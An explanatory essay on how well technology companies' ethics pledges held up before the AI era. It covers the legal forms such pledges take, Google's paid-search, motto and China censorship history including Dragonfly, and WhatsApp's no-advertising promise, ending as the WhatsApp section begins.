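# How durable technology companies' ethics pledges proved before the AI era

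## What a company pledge is and how its durability can be judged

A company pledge is a public promise to do, or not to do, something that the law did not require when the company made the promise. Technology companies have made many, including promises not to sell places in search results, to keep advertising out of messaging services, to keep device customers' data private, and to stay out of weapons work. More recently the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks also consist largely of pledges, but they are very recent, while the older promises have had time to succeed or fail.

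A pledge's durability is how long and how fully the company keeps it once doing so becomes a disadvantage. Durability is easiest to judge for a self-imposed restriction, which is a pledge to avoid a specific product, customer or practice. For example, anyone who opens a product can check whether the company has kept a promise like "We will never show advertisements."

### Who can undo a promise

Suppose a company runs a free messaging service and promises not to sell advertising. The promise can take at least five legal forms, which differ in who has to agree before the company can sell its first advertisement.

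The weakest form of pledge is a motto, which states a general value but gives no test for when the company has broken it. In this example, the motto might be "Your attention is your own". The company would not have to do anything to withdraw it. The chief executive could start selling advertisements and explain that tasteful ones respect people's attention, and nobody could say exactly when the company broke its word.

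If the company instead publishes the full sentence as a policy on its website, people can check whether the company keeps to it. But managers control the page and can rewrite it in an afternoon. They hold back because users may leave, staff may object, and journalists can compare the old page with the new one. A regulator may also take an interest, for reasons discussed below.

A charter clause is a pledge in the legal document that founds the company. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* sets out how to change such a clause. The board of directors first adopts a resolution setting out the amendment and declaring it advisable. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then vote for it. Because the count covers all such stock, not just the votes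 cast, a shareholder who doesn't vote in effect votes no. Shareholders cannot start the process themselves, and the people who use the messaging service have no vote. A charter is not a "forever" contract, according to Open Casebook's teaching text *DGCL Sec. 242*, but founders can make a clause harder to remove. They can require, say, an 80% vote to remove the advertising ban, and then only an 80% vote can remove the 80% rule.

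The company could also make its promise in a contract with outsiders, such as a phone maker that installs the app on condition that it stays free of advertising. To get out, the company must get the phone maker's consent, wait for the contract to end, or break it and risk paying damages. Contracts with ordinary users are often much weaker, because the terms of service commonly let the company change them. Under an open software licence, the company can put advertisements into its next version, but it generally cannot recall the version it has already released, and others can continue developing that version as an independent copy, called a fork.

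The last kind of pledge is an undertaking to a regulator, which companies usually give to settle a case or win approval for a merger. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, reached settlement orders with Facebook and Google after charging that both had violated their privacy promises. A company can get such an order changed or lifted only by persuading the commission that the facts or the law have changed, or that the public interest calls for it. If the company breaks the order, for example by showing advertisements the order forbids, it risks civil penalties. Orders typically expire after twenty years.

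These forms can be ranked from weak to strong only roughly. If a company's founder controls the board and most of the votes, a charter clause is about as strong as the founder's resolve to keep it. A contract gives little protection if the other party is willing to sell its consent.

### Directors, shareholders and founders

Boards have a legal reason to care about the cost of a pledge. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a suit against the directors and officers of Meta, Facebook's owner, Delaware's Court of Chancery reaffirmed in April 2024 that directors must maximize the long-term value of the corporation they serve. The court hears most of the important American company cases. *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024), by Orrick, the law firm that defended them, describes the duty as "firm-specific", meaning that directors have no duty to manage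 the company for the benefit of its shareholders' other investments or of the economy as a whole. The duty takes users into account only as a source of value for the corporation.

The duty leaves directors a lot of room in day-to-day business. A board can keep the messaging service free of advertising as long as it can rationally relate that choice to long-term profit, and arguing that users stay because they trust the company is usually enough. But when directors sell control of an ordinary Delaware company, the doctrine named after the 1986 *Revlon* case requires them to seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. If a bidder that plans to fill the app with advertisements offers more money than one that plans to keep them out, the directors have little ground for choosing the lower bid.

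Vice Chancellor Laster, the judge in *McRitchie*, has suggested that founders can use a company's charter to limit the duty to shareholders in advance. He gave the example of a company whose charter limits it to running a river ferry. Its directors cannot decide to leave that business and build a toll bridge, however profitable the bridge. A charter that limited the invented company to advertising-free messaging would presumably work the same way. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024) cautions that the judge made these remarks in passing, so they do not bind later courts, and that some scholars think the duty to shareholders is mandatory. In that analysis, J S Liptrap still finds the judge's reading likely correct, partly because Delaware's legislature often quickly overturns rulings it dislikes and left this one alone. That inference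 is reasonable, but it carries less weight than a decision by the state's supreme court would.

Since 2013 Delaware has also offered a ready-made alternative, a for-profit company called a public benefit corporation (PBC). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. It gives outsiders no right to enforce that balance.

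The first court ruling on what these directors owe in a sale of control came only on July 29, 2026, as Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Shareholders had sued over a financing that could lift two investors from about 25% of a PBC's stock to nearly 85%. The court dismissed the claims, finding that directors must balance all three interests and that they meet this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would ...". So a PBC board could sell the messaging service to the lower bidder who will keep it free of advertising, or take the higher offer and defend that as a fair balance. The PBC form therefore protects directors who want to keep a pledge but does little to make reluctant directors keep it.

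Founders who want to keep control for themselves more often turn to dual-class shares, which give some holders more votes per share than others. If a founder holds ten of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the public holds the other ninety, with one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, a majority, while owning a tenth of the company. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) found that about 10% of US companies going public in 2000 had unequal voting rights, compared with about 35% in 2025, with the recent growth concentrated in founder-led technology firms. At the rocket company SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, Elon Musk has about 42% of the rights to the company's cash but more than 80% of the votes.

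Critics object that this structure leaves nobody able to correct a founder. The Star's *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) quotes a warning from the Council of Institutional Investors, a group of large investors, that a "founder-knows-best approach" can entrench management over time. A founder who controls the vote can keep a pledge not to run advertising even if shareholders want the revenue, but can also abandon the pledge over the objections of shareholders who liked it.

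Founder control also doesn't mean that the founder will stay. Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class firms remain in office longer than others, and the theoretical work they review suggests that separating votes from cash rights can make a company easier to sell. In a firm with one class of shares, a buyer who wants control has to purchase a large block from an insider who knows more about the firm and can hold out for a high price. If a smaller block carries control, the buyer has less to purchase and the insider has less to bargain over. Adams and Ferreira's own evidence is descriptive, and they regard the question as open. Still, this is a reason not to rely on a founder's voting power to prevent a sale, since it blocks only sales the founder opposes.

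### When a broken promise is unlawful

Users' main protection in the United States is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. It makes the FTC an outside enforcer, meaning a person or body beyond a company's control that can make the company keep a pledge. Courts and licence holders can also be outside enforcers.

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement sent to Congress. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, which means likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The commission does not have to show that the company deceived anyone, and it presumes that express claims are material. "We will never show advertisements" fits the test well because it is an express claim about a central feature of the product.

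A motto is hard to challenge as deceptive, and the vaguer a pledge is, the less legal risk a company takes by breaking it. The commission generally does not pursue "puffing", which is obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. It also does not hold companies to every odd reading of their words. For example, it does not treat selling Danish pastry made in America as deception. It did, however, reject a seller's defence that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery.

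By 2004, the FTC had already used this power in a number of cases over websites' privacy statements, according to its *Enforcing Privacy Promises*. It later took action against the health companies GoodRx and BetterHelp for allegedly disclosing people's data for advertising after promising to keep it confidential. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the FTC warned companies offering AI models as a service that they must honour their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". A blog post or a remark at a launch may therefore count as much as a formal policy.

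Users have stronger grounds for complaint when a company drops a promise about data than when it drops one about advertising, because they cannot take back personal information they handed over on the strength of the promise. If the messaging company openly announces that advertisements will start next month, users can leave, and it is hard to say who has been misled. They have a much stronger complaint if it announces that it will now sell the messages they wrote last year.

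The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe raised the question of whether a buyer of its customers' data would have to keep the company's privacy promises. Ferguson (2025), then chairman of the FTC, wrote to the officials overseeing the case that "these types of promises to consumers must be kept" and that any buyer should expressly agree to be bound by 23andMe's privacy policies. The company's policy already said that its protections would still apply if the data passed to a new owner. The letter stated the FTC's position but was not a court ruling.

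Section 5 also depends on the FTC's willingness to enforce it, and the agency has become less independent. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may remove FTC commissioners without cause, overturning a 91-year-old precedent. Only Republican commissioners remained after President Trump fired the two Democrats, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The FTC remains active, and in September it confirmed an investigation of the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). But a president who dislikes a case can now replace the people who bring it, which matters most when the government itself wants a company to abandon a pledge.

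### Four pressures and four outcomes

Companies usually abandon a pledge under pressure, most commonly from growth. A service with a million users can run on its investors' money, but one with a billion has large bills and shareholders who expect a return. If it has pledged not to carry advertising, it also forgoes more revenue with every new user. Competition adds to the pressure, because the pledge starts to look like a disadvantage when a rival uses advertising revenue to fund better features. A change of control, in which new owners gain power over a company by sale, merger or share purchase, leaves the decision to people who never made the pledge and who may have paid a price based on the assumption that it would end.

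Unlike the other three, government demands may leave a company no lawful way to refuse. They strongly affect promises about data, censorship and military work but seldom affect those about advertising. Some companies allow for them from the start. 23andMe, for instance, told customers it would not share their information with law enforcement unless it received a valid court order, subpoena or search warrant.

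By the end of 2026 a pledge has one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning | The invented messaging service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | The company still observes the pledge | Nobody sees advertisements |
| Narrowed | The company observes it in a smaller area than it first promised | Paying users see none; everyone else does |
| Dropped | The company withdrew or broke it | Advertisements run throughout, even if the old promise is still on the website |
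| Lapsed | The pledge ended with the company, the product or its stated term | The service closed without ever having shown one |

A pledge that lapses when a company closes has not been broken, but it is weak evidence of durability. The company may have closed because it turned down money that the pledge ruled out.

The text of a pledge can be a poor guide to which outcome applies. The messaging company could leave its sentence unchanged and introduce "partner suggestions", which businesses pay for and which look exactly like advertisements. It could keep advertisements out of its own app but sell its users' data to firms that advertise to them elsewhere, or move everyone to a new app that the promise never covered. The opposite also happens when a cautious lawyer deletes the word "never" and reporters announce the end of the promise, but years later the company still shows no advertisements.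 So the practice has to count for more than the wording. The FTC similarly judges advertising claims by their overall impression, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately".

Even careful histories of individual pledges have limits as evidence. No register lists every promise technology companies have made, so anyone who follows them over decades has to choose cases instead of sampling at random. The share of those pledges that held is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often pledges hold in general. Statistical studies of corporate pledges are better suited to that question. Well-known cases also lean towards failure, because a promise is more likely to make news when a company breaks it than while the company is keeping it. Motives are even harder to establish, since companies seldom announce that they dropped a principle for money.

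A pledge also shows little about its durability if the company has never had to give anything up to keep it. If the messaging company has plenty of cash and no advertiser has ever approached it, ten years without advertisements are weaker evidence of durability than one year in which it needed the money and turned advertisers away.

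## Google: "Don't be evil", paid search listings and censorship in China

When Google promised not to sell places in its search results, rival search engines were already making money by selling theirs. Keeping the promise meant giving up revenue from the start, which makes it a better test of durability than a promise nobody wanted the company to break. Google is better known for its motto, "Don't be evil", and for refusing in 2010 to keep censoring its search engine in China. All three commitments later came under pressure, with quite different results.

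### One rule in place of twelve

Paul Buchheit, the engineer who created Gmail and was Google's 23rd employee, suggested the motto at a meeting about company values in 2000 (Livingston, 2007, *Paul Buchheit*). In one account collected in *“Don’t be evil” (Google motto)*, another engineer, Amit Patel, had already written it on a conference-room whiteboard, where Google's salespeople and their clients could see it. Douglas Edwards, who joined in 1999 to manage Google's brand, told Marketplace (2011) that Buchheit thought a long list of explicit rules was ridiculous. Programmers consider it bad practice to write ten or twelve rules where one would do.

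The comparison with programming has a weakness, because a computer applies a rule the same way every time, whereas people disagree about what is evil. A dozen narrow rules would have been clumsier than "Don't be evil", but it would have been much easier to check whether Google followed them.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, set one narrow rule in 2004, when the company was about to sell shares to the public. In the "Don't be evil" section of Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, addressed to prospective investors, they wrote that its search results were unbiased and that it took no payment "for them or for inclusion or more frequent updating". The rule allowed advertising, which was already Google's main source of revenue. Page and Brin said that Google labelled advertising clearly, and compared the company to a well-run newspaper whose advertisers have no influence on the articles.

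The wording was specific because search engines of the time sold several different things. A website could pay for a higher position in the results. It could pay just to be considered for them, an arrangement known as paid inclusion, in which the search engine's formula still decided the site's rank. Or it could pay for the search engine to revisit its pages more often, so that changes showed up sooner. In a 2012 MarTech column, *Once Deemed Evil, Google Now Embraces “Paid Inclusion”*, Danny Sullivan, a journalist who covered search, describes how companies such as AltaVista and Inktomi told the public that they had the freshest and most complete collections of web pages, while telling publishers that their pages might be missing or out of date unless they paid.

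Google had told Sullivan in 2001 that it had no plans for paid inclusion. In the main text of its 2004 share filing, it made a broader promise than in the founders' letter, saying that it applied the same principles "to each of our products and services". It gave the example of Froogle, its shopping search engine. Google told investors that users could be confident Froogle's results were "relevant and unbiased" because merchants were not charged to appear in them.

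For some years the promise probably helped Google more than it hurt. Microsoft and Ask.com ended their own paid-inclusion programmes later in 2004, which Sullivan attributes to pressure from Google, and Yahoo kept its programme until 2009. A promise is fairly easy to keep while it wins users from competitors, and this one became harder to keep once Google led the market and no longer needed to stand out.

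Page and Brin offered investors and users a safeguard against outside pressure in the form of dual-class shares. They warned that ordinary public ownership might endanger Google's independence. The Class A shares sold to the public carried one vote each, and the Class B shares that many existing holders kept carried ten. After the offering, Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, the chief executive, would control 37.6% of the votes, and executives and directors as a group would control 61.4%. The founders wrote that new investors would have little ability to influence strategy. They also wrote that Google had a responsibility to provide free and unbiased information, and that the share structure "helps ensure that this responsibility is met".

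This protected the promise from shareholders and hostile bidders but not from Google's own management, which began the first retreat from it.

### Charging merchants for a place

In 2011 Google added specialised search engines for flights and hotels to the one it already had for financial products. Sullivan found that companies seemed more likely to appear in them if they had a paid relationship with Google. Amit Singhal, the executive in charge of search, told him that Google could not answer some queries from web pages alone, so it had to license data or make deals with suppliers. He said Google had decided "to be super safe" and mark the results as sponsored.

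Sullivan asked whether shopping search might go the same way, and the day after his column appeared, Google announced that it would. His Search Engine Land report, *Google Product Search To Become Google Shopping, Use Pay-To-Play Model*, gave the details. The service, formerly called Froogle, had listed merchants for free since December 2002 and carried tens of thousands of them by 2012. Renamed Google Shopping, it would list only merchants who paid. Merchants would bid how much to pay when a listing led to a click or a sale, and a listing's rank would depend on both the bid and how relevant the listing seemed. Google confirmed that it had never before made a free search product entirely paid. Merchants would now pay for inclusion and position, both of which Google had ruled out in 2004.

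Sullivan accused Google of attacking its rivals' objectivity over paid inclusion and then quietly adopting the practice once it was the market leader. He thought the practice could be acceptable and made more sense in a specialised search engine than in general web search, and he praised Google for disclosing it better than many competitors did. He wanted someone at Google to admit to a change of mind.

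Google denied that its paid listings were "paid inclusion". In a statement to Sullivan, it said the term had historically meant results that a website owner paid for but that the search engine did not label differently from ordinary results. Google labelled its paid listings. Susan Wojcicki, the senior vice president who oversaw advertising, repeated the argument to a financial analyst, as Sullivan reported in Search Engine Land's *On Google Earnings Call, Google Ignores FTC Definition Of “Paid Inclusion”*.

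The reply fits the history poorly. The Federal Trade Commission's 2002 definition of paid inclusion covered "programs where the only sites listed are those that have paid" and did not mention labels. Google Shopping fits that definition exactly. The founders' letter also treated payment and labelling separately, ruling out payment for results and requiring labels only for advertisements.

Google had a better defence, but it amounts to saying that the company narrowed its pledge. Google could say that it had closed a search engine and opened an advertising service in its place. The founders had always allowed clearly labelled advertising, and merchants could still appear free of charge in Google's ordinary web results. On that view, Google kept its promise but applied it to fewer products. However, the 2004 filing had extended the promise to every product and had given shopping search as an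 example.

Google said it made the change to improve quality. Sameer Samat, who managed the product, said that merchants with a commercial relationship would supply better data. This had some basis, since Google had told merchants to include tax and shipping costs in their listings, and some were still ignoring the rule well past the deadline. A merchant who pays for an account has more to lose by cheating. But Google had run the service for nearly ten years without charging, and Microsoft's competing Bing Shopping still accepted free listings. A year later Sullivan searched Google Shopping for an Xbox One games console, and the cheapest offer led to a page reading "No such product". One failed search proves little, but he had not noticed much general improvement either.

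Nobody outside Google could stop the change. The FTC's guidelines on paid inclusion called only for clear disclosure, so Google could legally do what its own pledge had ruled out. Sullivan asked the commission whether it still considered the guidelines relevant, and after a month he had no answer. Microsoft ran advertisements mocking the change, but as far as Sullivan could tell consumers did not care, and Microsoft then closed Bing Shopping and copied Google's paid format. Rivals had earlier given up paid inclusion under pressure from Google's pledge, and that pressure ended when Google abandoned it.

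Google reversed a second promise about search soon afterwards. In December 2005, it had said that "there will be no banner ads" on its homepage or web results pages, to reassure users worried about a new partnership with AOL. In 2013 it began showing large image advertisements above the results when people searched for certain brand names, which it called a very limited test in the United States. MarTech's *Google’s Broken Promises & Who’s Running The Search Engine?* (2013) gives Sullivan's view of both reversals. One of the advertisers was an airline. In their 1998 academic paper describing Google, Page and Brin had given an airline's advertisement on searches for its own name as an example of advertising that a better search engine would make unnecessary.

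Sullivan objected less to the reversals than to Google's failure to explain them. Google had announced the shopping change on a blog for merchants instead of its main one, and it did not mention its earlier promise in its statement about the banners. He also could not find out who had made either decision, because Google would not say who was in charge of search. Because the promises were narrow, outsiders could see that Google had changed course, but they could not find out why or whom to hold responsible.

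Google later partly returned to its shopping promise. In April 2020, *It's now free to sell on Google* (Ready, 2020) announced that results on the Shopping tab would again consist mainly of free listings. Bill Ready, who ran Google's commerce business, presented this as help for shops that the coronavirus pandemic had closed, though he also said that Google was speeding up plans it already had. Two months later, *Bringing free retail listings to Google Search* (Ready, 2020) announced that free listings would also appear on the main results page, in a panel of offers for a particular product that had until then contained only sponsored links. Labelled shopping advertisements stayed at the top of the page. Neither announcement mentioned the promise of 2004. Google restored the free listings for its own reasons, eight years after removing them, and nothing obliged it to keep them.

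Throughout all this, Google continued to refuse payment for its ordinary web results. In its guide for website owners, it still says that it doesn't accept payment to visit a site more often or rank it higher. This central part of the 2004 promise has lasted more than twenty years, though Google could presumably have earned a great deal by breaking it. Keeping it is also in Google's commercial interest, because it protects the product that brings in the audience for the advertising. But Google never promised how much of the page the unpaid results would fill, and that omission matters more now than it did in 2004.

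### The motto moves to the last line

Google's code of conduct still contains the words "Don't be evil", despite many reports that they had been removed. In 2015 Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, whose code of conduct tells employees to "do the right thing". Google kept its own code, which continued to open and close with "Don't be evil".

In 2018 Google rewrote the opening of its code of conduct. The word "evil" had appeared four times in the old code but appeared only once in the new one, in the final sentence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s “Don’t Be Evil” No Longer Prefaces Code of Conduct*. Some news outlets wrongly reported that Google had deleted the motto altogether. The claim that Google quietly removed it in 2018 still appears in *Replacing “Don’t Be Evil”*, a guide to Google's values for small businesses. Google's current code, last updated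 in January 2024, ends with a request that employees remember "don't be evil" and speak up if they see something that seems wrong.

The edit did remove a substantive explanation from the old preface, where Google had said the motto was partly about "providing our users unbiased access to information". That explanation faintly echoed the founders' letter and gave the motto at least some connection to a practice that people could check. The surviving sentence keeps the motto but doesn't explain it.

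Three former Google software engineers, Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman and Paul Duke, nevertheless tried to enforce the motto. They had organised colleagues against work for US Customs and Border Protection, and Google dismissed them in November 2019 for what it called "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies, which they denied. In November 2021 they sued in a California court. According to WHYY's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed ‘Don’t Be Evil’ motto*, they argued that the motto was a term of their contracts because it was in the rules of conduct they signed when Google hired them. They said they had followed it by objecting to work they considered evil, and that Google had punished them for doing so.

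This argument was cleverer than it may sound, because Google told employees that it could dismiss them for breaking the code. The engineers' lawyer, Laurie Burgess, reasoned that a rule with that consequence "must have meaning", and pointed out that juries interpret unclear contract terms all the time. The engineers would have had difficulty showing that the term bound Google as well as its staff, and then persuading a jury of what counted as evil.

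No court decided either point, so whether "Don't be evil" can bind Google as a contract term remains untested. The engineers withdrew the suit on March 17, 2022, as part of a wider settlement (Vice, *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing*). The terms are confidential, and none of the dismissed workers got their jobs back. The settlement is poor evidence that Google feared the contract argument, because it faced more immediate trouble in a separate labour case. The judge in that case had ordered Google to hand over documents about its campaign against unions, and its chief legal officer was due to face questioning.

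### A censored site with an exit

Google's dealings with China strained its values more than shopping search did. Until 2006 the company kept its operations outside the country and offered Chinese users the same google.com as everyone else. McLaughlin (2006), the company's senior policy counsel, wrote in the post *Google in China* that google.com was unavailable in China about 10% of the time, Google Images about half the time and Google News always. Page wrote that filtering by Chinese internet providers also kept some content from users.

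In January 2006 Google opened a Chinese site, google.cn, and agreed to remove results that the Chinese authorities considered sensitive. McLaughlin wrote that filtering "clearly compromises our mission" of making information universally accessible, but argued that offering no usable search to a fifth of the world's population compromised it "far more severely". The following month Google told Congress that self-censorship conflicted with its "most basic values and commitments". Google was openly weighing one of its values against another, which a motto such as "Don't be evil" permits.

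Page listed the company's safeguards in Google's *2005 Founders' Letter*. Google would tell users whenever it removed results. It would keep services that held private communications, such as Gmail and the blogging service Blogger, on computers outside China. The uncensored google.com would stay available. Google would close google.cn if conditions there became unacceptable.

It is uncertain how much the safeguards achieved in daily use. Nart (2006), in *Google.cn Filtering*, tested the site in its first days and found that it removed the BBC's news site and two human rights organisations from the results, and that its filtering was "quite similar" to that of Chinese search engines. But later that year, Human Rights Watch found in *Race to the Bottom* that Yahoo censored its Chinese search engine much more heavily than Google did. The notice to users may have had some influence on others.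 Page believed it was the first of its kind in China, and Yahoo's Chinese service added one in July 2006, though Human Rights Watch thought Yahoo was perhaps responding to criticism.

The promise to close the site if necessary mattered most. Google did not define what conditions would be unacceptable, but the promise made leaving consistent with what the company had said on arrival. Google invoked it on January 12, 2010. In Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), David Drummond, its chief legal officer, reported a sophisticated cyber attack from China that had stolen some of its intellectual property and hit at least twenty other large companies. The attackers' main aim seemed to be the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They had reached only two accounts and had not read any messages, but Google also found that outsiders were routinely getting into the accounts of dozens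 of other activists, probably by tricking them or infecting their computers. Drummond recalled the 2006 promise to reconsider and wrote that Google was "no longer willing to continue censoring" its results on google.cn.

Talks with the Chinese government failed because officials insisted that self-censorship was a legal requirement. On March 22 Google stopped censoring search results and began redirecting visitors from google.cn to an uncensored Chinese-language service in Hong Kong. In Google's March update to *A new approach to China* (2010), Drummond explained that the company was keeping research and sales staff in mainland China and accepted that the government could block the new service at any time.

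Google's decision to stop censoring its search results in China was costly and made under direct pressure from a government, so it is strong evidence that Google meant what it said in 2006. But the Chinese government had required censorship all along, and Google acted only after four years, when it discovered an attack that threatened its own systems and users. The government had also blocked several of Google's other services over the preceding year.

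Google also never ruled out building another censored search engine. Drummond described the redirect as fulfilling "our promise to stop censoring search on Google.cn", and that promise covered only one website.

### Dragonfly

Google began building a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly, in the spring of 2017. Work sped up after Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive since 2015, met a senior Chinese official that December. The Intercept made the project public on August 1, 2018, in *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal* (2018). The search engine was an Android app that would block websites and searches about human rights, democracy, religion and peaceful protest.

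According to the news site, Dragonfly would have been considerably worse for its users than google.cn because it would have linked their searches to their phone numbers and shared their search histories with a Chinese partner company, from which the security services could obtain them. In 2006 Google had deliberately kept sensitive personal data out of China. The plan was also hard to reconcile with Google's other promises, including its membership of the Global Network Initiative, whose companies undertake to resist such censorship demands.

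Google responded that Dragonfly was only an exploration. Pichai told staff so at a meeting on August 16 and added that Google was "not close to launching a search product in China", according to The Intercept's *Google Executives Misled Staff in Meeting on China Censorship* (2018). His account conflicts with what Ben Gomes, the head of search, had told the Dragonfly team a month earlier. The Intercept published Gomes's remarks in full in *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google’s Official Story on China* (2018). He hoped to launch in six to nine months and wanted a version that the company could take "off the shelf" and deploy quickly if politics allowed. About 300 people had worked on the project, most of them full-time. Yet in September Gomes told a BBC reporter that "all we've done is some exploration", a claim that the BBC's *Leak chips away at Google's secrecy on China*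 later compared with the transcript.

The transcript also shows why Google wanted to return to China. "We are talking about the next billion users," Gomes told the team, and a huge share of the internet users Google was missing were in China. He presented returning as a duty under the company's mission to serve all the world's users. McLaughlin had made much the same argument in 2006, and Pichai made a version of it in public. *Employees urge Google to drop Chinese 'Dragonfly' project over human rights concerns* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018) records Pichai's statement that Google's tests had shown it could "serve well over 99 percent" of Chinese queries. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the censorship was meant to suppress the small remainder.

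In 2004 the founders had offered their voting power as a guarantee of Google's values. Page and Brin together still held a majority of the votes, but their control did nothing visible to prevent any of this. Brin had been a vocal opponent of Chinese censorship in 2010, yet he told the August meeting that he had known nothing about Dragonfly until the press exposed it. He did not denounce the project there, and spoke instead of "certain trade-offs". If his account is accurate, he could not have used his votes to oppose Dragonfly before the press reports.

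Google's staff were the first to resist in any number. Only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees had known of the project. In August some 1,400 protested inside the company, many by signing a letter anonymously. They had reason to think this might work, since a similar protest earlier that year had led Google to give up a military drone contract and publish principles for artificial intelligence. When executives would not answer their questions, eleven employees published an open letter under their own names on November 27, the same day Amnesty International protested outside Google offices in several countries. By the next day 445 employees had signed, including two directors and 36 managers, according to The Intercept's *Hundreds of Google Employees Tell Bosses to Cancel Censored Search* (2018). They were only about 0.5% of the workforce, but they were risking their careers. In a passage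 that Gizmodo printed, they wrote that many of them had joined partly because of Google's "previous position on Chinese censorship", a reference to its 2010 refusal to censor search results.

The most damaging blow to Dragonfly seems to have come from Google's own privacy team. Google owned a Chinese web directory called 265.com, which passed its visitors' searches on to Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Dragonfly's engineers had used records of those searches to see which results China's censorship system would block, and had compiled a list of thousands of banned websites. Google's rules required the privacy team to review any such use of people's searches, but the team learned of it only from the press.

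*Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (The Intercept, 2018) reports that Google barred the engineers from using the data after the team confronted the executives in charge. The engineers had to use Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia, which were too different to be of much use. Google then moved several groups of them to projects for other countries. One source called the lost data "integral to Dragonfly". An ordinary internal procedure unrelated to censorship may therefore have done more to stop the project than any statement of Google's values. But the account relies on unnamed sources, and Google did not comment on it.

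A bipartisan group of six senators also called the plan "deeply troubling", and Vice President Mike Pence told Google to end it immediately. In December Pichai told Congress that there were no plans to launch "right now" but would not rule out a future launch. According to TechSpot (2019), employees reported in March 2019 that they had seen some 900 changes to Dragonfly's code between December and February, when the project had supposedly stopped. Google dismissed this as "wholly inaccurate speculation". On July 16, 2019, Senator Josh Hawley asked Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for public policy, whether the company had abandoned Dragonfly. Bhatia replied, "Yes, we have terminated that," according to the transcript published by Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019).

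Nearly all of these obstacles depended on the leak. Until August 2018, Dragonfly had money, staff and the chief executive's support, while the privacy team, most employees and, by his own account, one of the founders did not know about it. The one serious obstacle that did not depend on publicity was the need for the Chinese government's approval, and the trade war between the United States and China had slowed those negotiations. The outcome looks partly like luck, because if Beijing had agreed early in 2018, Google might have launched the app before anybody had a chance to object.

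Google has not opened a censored search engine in mainland China since 2010, so in practice it has kept that year's refusal to censor results there, although it spent about two years preparing to abandon that position. It has not made a firmer commitment. When BuzzFeed News asked about Bhatia's answer for *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has “Terminated” The Chinese Search App Dragonfly* (2019), Google said that the answer did not reflect a new development and that it still had "no current plans" to launch search in China.

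## WhatsApp: no advertising and no data sharing after the sale to Facebook

Unlike Google's founders, who kept control of their company, the founders of the messaging app WhatsApp sold theirs to Facebook in 2014. They told users that nothing would change. They had promised that WhatsApp would carry no advertisements and that messages would stay private, and had said the company had no interest in its users' data. Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, began using WhatsApp data for its own advertising within three years of announcing the purchase and put advertisements in the app after eleven years. But it also made private messages much harder for outsiders to read than before the sale.

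### A dollar a year

Jan Koum and Brian Acton founded WhatsApp in 2009, after a combined twenty years at Yahoo, which made its money from advertising. Acton wrote a note reading "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!" and Koum kept it taped to his desk, according to *WhatsApp Milestone*, a post by WhatsApp's main investor, Sequoia Capital.

Koum gave his reasons in a 2012 post, which Mother Jones' *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message* printed in full. He wrote that advertisements interrupt people and insult their intelligence, and that companies selling them put many of their engineers to work collecting and sorting personal data. WhatsApp's engineers did no such work, he said, and he told users, "Your data isn't even in the picture." Koum treated the promise about data as a consequence of the promise about advertising, since a company that sells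 no advertisements has little use for the data. But this reasoning holds only while the company is independent, because an owner with several apps can keep one free of advertisements and use its data to sell them in another.

WhatsApp collected very little data about its users. It asked for a phone number but not a name, age or address, and it deleted messages from its servers after delivering them. This was the early form of its promise to keep messages private.

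WhatsApp charged a dollar a year after a free first year instead of selling advertisements. When people asked why, Koum wrote, the answer was "Have you considered the alternative?" When Sequoia began working with WhatsApp in January 2011, the company had more than a dozen direct competitors, all supported by advertising.

The fee was a possible alternative to advertising, but it did not yet cover the service's costs. WhatsApp earned $10.2 million in revenue in 2013, less than three cents for each of its 400 million active users, and lost $138.1 million, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook $22 Billion WhatsApp Deal Buys $10 Million in Sales* (2014). It lost another $232 million in the first half of 2014, mostly because of shares and options for employees, but TIME reported that day-to-day operations also lost money.

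Many of WhatsApp's 400 million users did not pay the fee of a dollar a year. The first year was free, WhatsApp asked only some people to pay after that, and many had no bank card. If everyone had paid, the fee would have raised about $400 million a year, which looks like plenty for a company with 32 engineers. The founders had kept their promise with investors' help, and it was still unclear whether the fee could ever support the service alone.

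### The terms of the sale

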